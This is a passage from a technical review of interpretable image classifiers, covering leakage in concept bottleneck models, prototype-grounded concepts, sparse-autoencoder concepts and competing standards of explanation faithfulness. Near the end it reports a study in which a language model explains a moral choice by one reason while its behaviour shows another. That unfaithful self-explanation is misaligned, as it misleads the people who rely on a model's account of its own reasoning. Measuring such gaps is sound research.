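With labels for each image, a probe on the CEM's displayed scores was 15 points less accurate than the CEM itself. A probe on its hidden vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in the vectors and the probing method could find it. An ordinary CBM predicts the class from its concept scores alone, and its smaller gaps may only mean that the probe and the model's last layer were trained differently.

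Rounding the concept scores to yes or no removes any information encoded in their decimal places. This clearly lowers accuracy for models trained on labels for each image, but lowers it by less than one point for models trained on species labels. In the usual setting, then, the rounded scores identify most species by themselves. Rounding can't prevent this, because the concept detector encodes the species in its yes-or-no answers.

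### Where the information enters

The next experiment varied the concept detector. In the audit's test model, a backbone produces a grid of features, and a separate projection for each concept $i$ turns the features at position $(u,v)$ into a vector $z_i(u,v)$. The score is the highest cosine similarity between this vector and a learned concept vector $p_i$:

$$s_i(x)=\max_{u,v}\frac{z_i(u,v)^\top p_i}{\lVert z_i(u,v)\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

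In a standard CBM, a long feature vector can raise many concept scores at once without matching any concept better. The cosine ignores the vector's length, which removes this possible source of extra information. After training the detector, Saralajew and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could predict the species from the concept scores. They compared ResNet-50, whose receptive fields cover most or all of the photograph, with BagNet, whose receptive fields cover only small patches. All the models in the table learned from species labels.

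| Backbone and training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches, concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches, concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches, concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches, concepts and classes jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The largest drop, from 72% to 43%, comes with the switch from the whole image to 33-pixel patches. Much of the species information in the ResNet's scores must therefore have come from outside a local patch. The further drops are harder to interpret because a 9-pixel patch is too small to show a wing pattern or beak shape. Even in the first step, wrong concepts per photograph rise from about five to eleven, and these errors alone make species harder to recognise.

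The effect of joint training is clearer because the backbone stays the same. Species accuracy rises by 12 points and concept accuracy falls by 20, so the class loss has pushed the scores away from their concept labels and towards whatever distinguishes the species.

### The head as a stand-in for the wing

The audit shows that the small-patch model hasn't learned the concepts properly, even though its 43% is close to the 37.5% that true concepts support. Each score comes from one patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so Saralajew and colleagues could check where that patch lay. They counted a hit if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the annotated body part, in an image 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present and whose part was visible.

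| Part the concept describes | Hits, trained on species labels | Hits, trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When every photograph of a species gets the same concept labels, the model mostly predicts body, wing and tail concepts from the head. A photograph can be labelled "black tail" even if the tail is out of sight, so the best evidence for the label is whatever identifies the species most reliably, which on many birds is the head. Labelling each image separately weakens this shortcut, but the patches for tail and leg concepts still almost never lie on the right part. The labels determine which part of the photograph a score uses, even when small receptive fields limit how much of it the score can use.

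In a second test, which works for any model, the researchers blurred the part of the image that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the CEM, where scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.034 on average, about twice as much as when they blurred a random region. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen the answer change while the score for that part stayed almost the same.

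The fall was much larger in the small-patch model, at 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the fall came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of its concepts by only 0.135.

Saralajew and colleagues are careful not to overstate these results, which come from one dataset and one list of concepts. They didn't test every combination of design choices, and replacing a ResNet with a BagNet changes more than the receptive field. The CBM and CEM also used a smaller backbone and uncropped photographs, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the test model's. The location test ignores concepts that the model wrongly reports as present.

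Other experiments also suggest that concept scores carry more than their concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels of two datasets of everyday objects before training, so that they no longer matched the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. CBMs with yes-or-no concepts fell to about that level, but a label-free CBM remained almost as accurate as before. Supplying all the true concepts to a normally trained label-free CBM sharply lowered its accuracy. Part of that drop may be due to the scale of its scores, which has no natural value for "true", but the shuffling test doesn't have this problem.

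### The case for letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can name every relevant property in advance. If the list lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, so practical models need another way to get the missing information from the image to the last layer.

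He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $Y$ be the class, $X$ the image and $C$ the true concepts. The model's internal representation of concept $i$ has a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. $I(A;B\mid D)$ is the information that $A$ gives about $B$ to someone who already knows $D$. The first condition, sufficiency, requires that the remainders together supply what the concepts lack:

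$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

The second, localisation, requires that what a concept contributes to the class prediction be in the part that a correction changes:

$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where $\hat C_{-i}$ and $C_{-i}$ are the model's representations and the true values of all the other concepts. The code with 0.91 and 0.93 fails this test. It has no separate remainder, and a correction destroys it.

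To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong class predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value. He proves that minimising this loss gives sufficiency if corrections leave the remainders unchanged. He does not prove the same for localisation, but suggests that it follows because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, using a model whose last layer also receives 500 unnamed numbers. The model named 73.3% of the species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and its concept scores were about as good. It also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the independent CBM, compared with 2.0 without the additional loss. Some other leaky models barely responded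 to corrections until he added the loss, so he doesn't claim that all leakage is harmless.

This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but a weaker defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But the concepts in such a model account for everything that reached its last layer, even if they leave out some of what makes a bird a particular species. The leaky model is far more accurate because it also uses 500 unnamed numbers, and a user who reads the 22 scores doesn't see what those numbers contributed.

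His results also provide little evidence about grounding. The concept scores are good in that they match the species labels, but a score computed from the head can match those labels just as well. In another of his experiments, an ordinary network learned to respond to corrections without a training loss that penalized wrong concepts. The neurons he corrected had an average AUC of only 0.81 for the concepts they stood for. So a model can make good use of a value a person supplies even if its own value for the same concept is unreliable.

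The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but they ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Leakage is difficult to measure precisely because doing so requires estimating the information in long lists of continuous numbers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore uses artificial data in which the researchers control how much leaks. Benign leakage is acceptable for users who care most about accuracy and corrections, provided the display makes clear that the listed concepts are only part of the reason for the classification.

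### Prototypes as evidence for concepts

In April 2026, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, proposed a repair for the second failure. Their model lets users see what each concept stands for by tying it to example images. It first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and the nose in a photograph of a face, and blacks out everything else for each part. It then compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, and each prototype has its own list of concepts. If $q_j$ is the probability that the part matches prototype $j$, and $\pi_{jl}$ is the probability of concept $l$ for that prototype, then

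$$P(c_l=1)=\sum_j q_j\,\pi_{jl}$$

If the hair in a photograph matches a blond prototype with probability 0.8 and a brown one with probability 0.2, the concept "blond hair" gets a score of about 0.8. The model rounds this score to "yes" before it predicts the class, so the decimals can't pass hidden information to the prediction.

Users can inspect all the prototypes and their concepts in one table. "Brown hair" then means "looks like this example or that one". The model turns each prototype into an image and computes the prototype's features from that image, to stop the prototype from containing anything the image doesn't show. Halfway through training, it also projects the prototypes onto real image parts, much as ProtoPNet does.

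Errors in the table are easy to correct. In one test, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 30% of the handwritten threes and fours in the training data. Correcting the resulting prototypes by hand raised concept accuracy on clean test images from 92.8% to 97.8%. One correction can fix the predictions for many images, whereas an intervention in an ordinary CBM fixes the prediction for only one.

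The model loses little accuracy. Its species accuracy on CUB was 63.4%, compared with 63.6% for a CBM and 64.5% for an ordinary network on the same features. On faces, its concept accuracy was 2.8 points below the CBM's.

For faces, the repair works only partly. Blacking out the rest of the photograph prevents the pixels of the mouth from directly affecting "blond hair", but the outline of the mask still depends on the whole image. The table shows which examples stand for a concept but not which property of the hair produced a match, so a match could still depend on compression artefacts, as in ProtoPNet. Colamonaco and colleagues claim that people can verify the concepts, but they support this with example rows of the table rather than a user study.

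On birds, the repair hardly addresses the problem that the audit found. The model treats the whole photograph as a single part. It works on feature vectors, so its prototypes aren't pictures. The vectors come from a ResNet-18 that had already learned to predict both the species and the concepts, so they can draw on the entire bird and have been shaped by the class labels. With 350 prototypes for 200 species, a prototype may well stand for a typical bird of one species and carry that species' list of concepts. The model would then recognise the species first and then look up its concepts. Blurring the wings and tails would show whether it does, but the paper reports no such test.

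The same doubt applies to one of its better results. When a user corrects a concept, the model can discard all prototypes that disagree with the correction, which often fixes other concepts too. This worked especially well on CUB. But if each prototype stands for a species, discarding prototypes mostly rules out species, and the other concepts improve because the remaining species share them.

### What a correction then means

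Take the two species and weights from the earlier example of a correction. Suppose only the males of species A have red wings, but the model learned from species labels and computes the "red wing" score from the head. Its next image shows a brown-winged female.

| | Red wing | Curved beak | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.6 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
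| After the correction | 0 | 0.9 | 3 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

The model recognises the head of species A, gives "red wing" a high score and correctly predicts A. A birdwatcher sees that the wing is brown and sets the score to 0. The last layer has learned to associate a low score with the absence of species A's head, so this accurate correction changes the prediction to B, which is wrong.

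Saralajew and colleagues describe this danger but didn't test corrections, so their audit doesn't show how often it happens. The usual experiments on CUB can't show this either. In those experiments, a simulated expert supplies the concept labels assigned to the bird's species, and each species has its own combination of labels. Supplying all 112 therefore identifies the species, so accuracy can rise even if no score has anything to do with the part it describes.

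Independent training avoids part of the problem, because the last layer learns from the concept labels rather than the detector's scores. But if those labels were assigned by species, "red wing" still means "belongs to a species that usually has red wings". The last layer has to learn from labels for each photograph if a correction is to mean what a birdwatcher sees. On CUB, the best classifier trained only on such labels was right 37.5% of the time, so a model that used nothing else would probably misidentify most of the birds.

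## Concepts learned from the network's own features

A list of 112 attributes leaves out much of what distinguishes 200 bird species, which encourages leakage. Another approach is to look for recurring patterns in the features that a trained network already computes and use those patterns as the concepts.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for taking concepts from the network's own features. A list written in advance may contain concepts that don't help with the task or that can't be learned from the images. A network may also have learned something that experts don't know yet. Other researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

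### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidates for concepts are the network's feature maps, also called channels. But a single channel often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more patterns than they have channels, so each pattern corresponds to a direction in feature space, and these directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for finding these directions. It turns a feature vector $a$ into a much longer list of concept activations $u$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

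$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(a-b)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat a=b+\sum_k u_k v_k$$

The first step is the encoder, with weights $W$ and biases $b_e$. The second is the decoder, which has one dictionary vector $v_k$ for each concept, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training needs no labels. It minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k u_k$$

so the copy has to stay close to the original while using little total activation. A TopK autoencoder replaces the penalty with a fixed limit and keeps only the largest few activations. Nothing in either version refers to people, so there is no guarantee that anyone can make sense of the resulting concepts.

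### Describing a network or running inside it

Most autoencoders only describe a network, which still computes the image's class from the original vector $a$. One can also place the autoencoder in the forward pass, the chain of calculations from image to class, so that the later layers receive $\hat a$ instead of $a$.

Suppose the feature vector is $a=(1.5,\,1.6)$ and the later layers compute the logit $2a_1-a_2=1.4$. A TopK autoencoder that can keep one concept has the dictionary vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which are also its encoder weights. The concept activations are therefore 1.5, 1.6 and 2.18. The autoencoder keeps only the largest and reconstructs the feature vector as $\hat a=2.18\times(0.6,\,0.8)\approx(1.31,\,1.74)$, which would give a logit of 0.87.

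If the autoencoder only describes the network, it accounts for 0.87 of the logit and leaves 0.53 unexplained. If it is instead part of the forward pass, the logit is 0.87 and all of it comes from the one active concept. The explanation is then complete, but the classifier it explains is slightly different from the original network.

### FaCT

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) freezes a trained B-cos network and fits a TopK autoencoder to the features of one layer. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, which all classes share, and in most versions each cell of the feature grid may use 16 or 32 of them. The network's later layers receive only the features rebuilt by the autoencoder.

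Because these later layers are B-cos layers, each logit is a weighted sum of the concept activations. If $U_{ijk}$ is the activation of concept $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, then

$$y^c=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^c_{ijk}(U)\,U_{ijk}\Big)$$

and the term in brackets is the contribution of concept $k$ to class $c$. The layers before the autoencoder are B-cos layers too, so the total activation of a concept is in turn a weighted sum of the pixel values $x_p$:

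$$\sum_{i,j}U_{ijk}=\sum_p \tilde W^k_p(x)\,x_p$$

The software can therefore draw an exact contribution map for every concept.

Both sums require an autoencoder without biases, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed the decoder offset $b$ and the encoder bias $b_e$. Otherwise, part of a concept's activation would come from the encoder bias rather than from any pixel, and part of the logit would come from the decoder offset rather than from any concept.

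Inserting autoencoders at several layers makes it possible to trace later concepts to earlier ones. For a photograph of a school bus, an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit, and an early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later wheel concept. Concepts shared between classes also help to explain mistakes. When the network labelled a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to the logits for both classes.

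As with exact sums over pixels, a concept's contribution need not equal the effect of removing it. In the numerical example, the second concept has an activation of 1.6 before the TopK step but contributes nothing because it isn't selected. It would replace the third concept if the third's activation fell below 1.6, but a list of contributions doesn't show this.

To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, largest first. The logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by either of two post-hoc importance measures. In early layers, part of the drop came from a few concepts that are active in every image and probably represent the average feature vector. Contributions still gave the better ranking when the researchers left these concepts in place.

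### Accuracy and consistency

FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the unmodified B-cos network in the main comparison, which covered two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The autoencoder added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also wanted to know whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images. Human part labels were of limited use, because they omit things like a ship's mast or a helmet. The researchers therefore used DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. For each image $I$, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels, weighted by the concept's contribution map, which gives a vector $e_k(I)$. The consistency of concept $k$ is

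$$\sum_{I\neq J}S_k(I)\,S_k(J)\,\cos\big(e_k(I),e_k(J)\big)$$

where $S_k(I)$ is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on image $I$. The C²-score is the average over all concepts minus the value for a random concept with random maps. This subtraction matters for methods that learn separate concepts for each class. Within a single class even random maps score about 0.40, because the images resemble each other, while across all of ImageNet they score almost zero.

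FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 in the last block of a ResNet-50, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the plain B-cos network. In a middle layer of DenseNet-121, the figures were 0.39 and 0.11. The test relies on DINOv2, another opaque network, so a high score means that the marked regions have similar DINOv2 features.

### The user study

In a more direct test, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable and consistent they found concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated 200 randomly chosen FaCT concepts from DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 channels of the plain B-cos network. Each question showed the ten images with the highest activation. Every FaCT concept appeared in two versions, with and without contribution maps, and no volunteer saw both.

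Participants found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the channels in both layers. This result agrees with the C²-score. All 38 participants' ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the score, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7.

The evidence that the maps themselves help is weaker. Early-layer concepts were rated about half a point higher on average with maps, and one concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points. But the plotted comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. With 38 people spread over ten groups, each version got about four ratings, so some of those low scores were probably due to chance. A second set of ratings would then tend to be higher even if the maps made no difference. The study also measured whether people thought they saw a common pattern, not whether they could identify it in a new image.

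### Discover-then-Name

FaCT's concepts have no names, so users have to work out from the example images what each one stands for. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) had already named learned concepts automatically in *Discover-then-Name*. They train the autoencoder on the image features of CLIP, which places images and texts in the same feature space. Each dictionary vector $v_k$ is a direction in that space, so they compare it with CLIP's text features for the 20,000 most frequent English words and take the closest word as the concept's name. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the concept activations.

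The autoencoder learns from a general collection of captioned photographs without using the captions. The same concepts are used for every classification task, so only the last layer needs retraining. One classifier, trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, used five concepts per class. When Rao and colleagues kept only the concepts that described birds, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds in front of land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds in front of water.

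The full model is nearly as accurate as a linear classifier on CLIP's features, but its explanations can be long. De Santis and colleagues also trained versions with shorter explanations, in which about five concepts accounted for 95% of each class score on average. This reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 60.2%, from the original model's 79.5%. On CUB, accuracy was only 48.1%, probably because general concepts from captioned photographs describe few of the details that separate bird species.

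Discover-then-Name also works on one feature vector for the whole image, so it can't show where a concept is.

### DisParQ

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) assigns concepts to places in an image. Like a standard sparse autoencoder, it compresses features into a few concepts and rebuilds the features from them. It starts from the frozen features of DINOv2, enlarged to a finer grid, and has a dictionary of 1,024 concepts. For each image, it selects the 16 concepts that best match the features, then assigns each grid cell the single closest of these, such as "wheel".

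A car's wheel and a bicycle's wheel differ, so the system also stores an attribute for each concept in the image. It averages the features of the concept's region, subtracts the concept's stored vector and replaces the difference with an entry from a learned codebook. A small transformer, the decoder, then receives one vector for each cell $u$:

$$t_u=e_{p_u}+q_{p_u}+\mathrm{PE}_u$$

Here $p_u$ is the cell's concept, $e$ represents the concept's identity, $q$ its attribute, and $\mathrm{PE}_u$ the cell's position. The decoder reproduces DINOv2's summary of the whole image from these vectors, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the reproduction. The concepts are learned without class labels or text.

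The table compares both systems with linear classifiers on the unmodified features.

| System and backbone | Dataset | Original features | Through the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| DisParQ, DINOv2 | ImageNet | 83.4% | 83.2% |
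| DisParQ, DINOv2 | CUB | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| DisParQ, DINOv2 | Stanford Cars | 93.2% | 91.0% |

This accuracy depends on more than the short list of parts. Removing the attributes lowers it by 12.2 points, so a user who reads only the names of the parts misses much of what the classifier used. The decoder also receives the shape and position of every region, which could carry information about the class, as the outline of a mask can. The features come from a vision transformer, so those of a cell assigned to "wheel" may also contain information about the rest of the car.

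Pardyl and colleagues measure a concept's contribution in DisParQ by removing the concept, running the decoder again and recording how far the logit falls, because the decoder does not give a sum of contributions. The four largest falls made up between 56% and 100% of the total across concepts whose removal lowered the logit. Unlike FaCT's contributions, these falls directly measure the effect of removing a concept, but they need not add up to the logit.

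In a study, 120 participants looked at a concept and picked the region that matched it from four in a new image. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, an earlier concept system built on CLIP features. Guessing would give 25%. This is stronger evidence than ratings alone, because participants could answer incorrectly. However, the study tested only whether people recognise the concepts, and Pardyl and colleagues warn that a visually coherent concept may encode a spurious correlation.

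### What the rebuilding loses

In one experiment on DINOv2 features from photographs of rabbits, a standard TopK autoencoder reproduced only about 57% of the variance. If the autoencoder were used only to describe the network, over 40% of the variation would go unexplained. When the autoencoder is part of the forward pass, whatever it drops can no longer affect the class, so the loss shows up as lower accuracy.

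Discarding the part of a network's features that the concepts don't capture often does little harm to accuracy. Gong and colleagues rebuilt CLIP's image features from a few concepts, and their model reached 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 83.9% for a linear classifier on the complete features. Much of what such methods discard seems to have little to do with the class. But someone who wants to know why the original network made a particular mistake still has to check that the modified one makes it too.

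### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same features can learn different concepts. To measure this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, pair up the vectors of two dictionaries so that their average cosine similarity is as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^\top v'_{\pi(i)}$$

All vectors have length 1, and $\pi$ is the pairing. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 that differed only in their random starting values, the average over pairs was about 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpreted this to mean that about half of the concepts recurred and half were new. The average would be the same if the vectors in every pair were 60 degrees apart, so it does not show how many concepts recurred.

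Their remedy requires every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real feature vectors, or to lie close to one. Repeated runs then gave much more similar dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that these runs started from the same dictionary. In their experiment on the rabbit photographs, the average cosine distance between two runs was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.243 for the proposed method, and only 0.068 for ordinary autoencoders that shared a starting dictionary. The shared start therefore explains the similarity better than the new constraint does, although the image experiment covered just one class.

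FaCT's dictionaries scored 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one on Fel and colleagues' measure. These scores come from comparing autoencoders with different limits on the number of active concepts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.5.

FaCT's classifier computes its logits from whatever concepts a run produces, so an unstable dictionary does not make its explanations false. But the instability weakens the claim that these are the concepts the original network had learned, since another run might have divided the same features differently.

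### Concepts without names and names that don't fit

Some learned concepts are useless to a reader. In FaCT's training runs, some concepts never became active, and others were active in more than 60% of all cells. Participants gave some of the remaining concepts low ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model without such concepts could be as accurate.

Standard measures of learned concepts, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, don't identify the interpretable ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer what a concept stands for from captions of image patches, and then to predict from that inference how active the concept would be in other patches. Concepts with more accurate predictions were scored as more interpretable, and a user study supported this score. The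 standard measures correlated neither with the score nor with one another.

An interpretable concept can still be given a poor name. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two bridge concepts were named "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary corrected the names. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried another naming method on FaCT, the concept they had described as limbs was named "flexible". Even a perfect vocabulary wouldn't give every concept a single name. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that the match can be many-to-many, with several learned concepts sharing one human concept and several human concepts fitting one learned concept.

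One can test a concept's name by checking whether it predicts which images activate the concept. *MedSAE* (2025) describes such a test for X-rays, in which a medical vision-language model has to pick out those images using the proposed name. A wrong name can pass if it describes something that usually occurs with what the concept responds to. If patients with a disease usually have a tube in the chest, a concept that responds to the tube could pass under the name of the disease.

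De Santis and colleagues treat each name as "only a hypothesis" and train a new concept layer instead of using the autoencoder's activations as concept scores. A multimodal language model names each concept and then labels about 1,000 images for its presence, which costs roughly $370 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The new layer learns from these labels. With about five concepts per explanation, the resulting model reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.2% for the original network. The scores follow the names more closely, but they are no longer the features that the autoencoder found. Leakage also remains. On CUB, models trained with random words as concepts did far better than chance, and with ten or more concepts per explanation they were about as accurate as models trained with the real concepts.

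## What an explanation should be faithful to

Researchers disagree about what an explanation should be faithful to. Some judge it by the model's calculation, some by the model's outputs on other images, and some by how the image relates to the class in the real world. The choice of standard affects whether the new concept layer of De Santis and colleagues explains a decision better than the network's original features.

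### Three standards

An explanation meets the computation standard if it consists of what the model used to reach its output. Most designers of interpretable networks hold this view. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe them as the camp that believes only models designed to be explained can be explained. The rival camp believes that post-hoc methods can explain black boxes too, though with difficulty. Both camps want explanations that are true to the model, but they disagree about how to get them.

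By the behaviour standard, an explanation is right if it helps someone predict the model's output on changed inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a measure. An observer sees the model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

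$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models that explained their own answers in words, and found gains of 11% to 37%. The same idea would work for images, for example by showing people an attribution map and asking them to predict the classifier's answer when the bird's wing is covered.

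A third group ask what the marked features have to do with the class itself. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, require that an explanation mark a feature $X_j$ as important only if the feature is statistically related to the class $Y$:

$$X_j\text{ marked as important}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j\not\perp Y$$

The symbol on the right means "not independent of". This association standard works in one direction only, so an explanation may leave out a feature that is related to the class. Haufe and colleagues defend the standard by pointing to how people use explanations. A doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis is based on real signs of disease, and a scientist may hope to find new ones. Neither can learn this from an explanation that describes only the model.

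### A model that subtracts the lighting

Subtracting the background from the object, which helps to make the gradient maps of ordinary networks look noisy, also separates the three standards. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small example. Take an image with two pixels. The object pixel contains a signal $z$, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus the lighting $\eta$. The background pixel contains only the lighting, which varies independently of the class:

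$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=z$$

With a signal of 1 and a lighting of 5, the pixels are 6 and 5, and the model's output is 1. The background pixel alone gives no information about the class, since a 5 is equally likely for both classes. But the model needs it to determine the class, because an object pixel of 6 could also come from a signal of −1 under a lighting of 7.

A feature like the background pixel is called a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the class but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Its weight can even be larger than that feature's. If the background surface reflects only half of the light, its pixel value is 2.5, and the model has to multiply it by −2 to cancel the lighting.

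| Standard | Should the explanation mark the background? |
|---|---|
| Computation | Yes. The model subtracts 5. |
| Behaviour, when only the background pixel changes | Yes. Raising it by 1 lowers the output by 1. |
| Behaviour, when the lighting changes | No. Both pixels change and the output stays at 1. |
| Association with the class | No. The pixel is independent of the class. |

The behaviour standard gives two answers, depending on which changes a person has in mind. Haufe and colleagues write of a similar example that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true if the intervention is turning up a lamp, but not if it is editing one pixel in the image file.

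Most of the common attribution methods mark the background. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. The pattern method does not mark the background, because it replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, the output equals $z$, so the object pixel gets $\operatorname{Cov}(z+\eta,\,z)=1$ and the background pixel gets $\operatorname{Cov}(\eta,\,z)=0$. These values meet the association standard, but a person who saw only them would wrongly expect editing the background pixel to have no effect.

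### Objections and replies

An explanation that meets the computation standard can still mislead, because a model can use a feature for opposite purposes. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured one. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may conclude that sex is a risk factor. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting that attribute or removing its influence from the other features.

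One defence of the standard, which seems partly right, is that the explanation was true and the clinician read too much into it. The sentence "The model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex" describes the calculation and wouldn't mislead anyone. A map or list with one number per feature can't express this, so the example is a stronger objection to that form of explanation than to the standard.

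However, built-in explanations mostly have the same form. A concept bottleneck model might have a concept "photographed in shade" that is unrelated to the species but corrects the score for "dark plumage". A user would see it listed as a reason, with a large negative weight. Haufe and colleagues stress that even simple linear models can't be interpreted without knowing how their features are related in the data.

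The standard is also hard to apply because, as *Trained models as scientific specimens* (2026) notes, judging an explanation requires knowing what the model relies on. Built-in explanations avoid this difficulty only for the steps they cover. Even for those steps, there can be more than one way to split a result into parts that add up to it exactly.

The behaviour standard can expose a false explanation without access to the calculation. In one case from Mayne and colleagues, a language model had to choose whether a car should swerve. It let four men die and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes of the pedestrians were swapped, it chose to swerve.

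But models can behave alike for different reasons. Add a second background pixel, $x_3=\eta$, to the example. One model computes $x_1-x_2$ and another computes $x_1-x_3$, and they agree on every evenly lit photograph. An explanation of one would predict the other's output equally well, although they use different background pixels. Their outputs would differ if a shadow fell on only one of those pixels, so a defender of the behaviour standard can reply that the test should include shadows. The more such changes the test includes, the closer the behaviour standard comes to the computation standard, and the more it depends on images that may never occur.

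Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is false for the models with two background pixels as long as the test contains only ordinary photographs.

The association standard can hide the errors a developer is looking for. Suppose a network trained on too few images has learned a large weight for a corner pixel that has nothing to do with the class. An explanation that meets the standard must not mark that pixel. Haufe and colleagues largely accept this, writing that a developer who wants to see all the features a model uses needs a different explanation from a doctor who worries about misleading correlations, and that no single explanation serves both.

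A second problem is that some features are informative only in combination. Suppose a device is faulty if exactly one of its two lamps is on, and each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither lamp alone gives any information about the fault, but together they determine it. Taken literally, the criterion forbids marking either lamp.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

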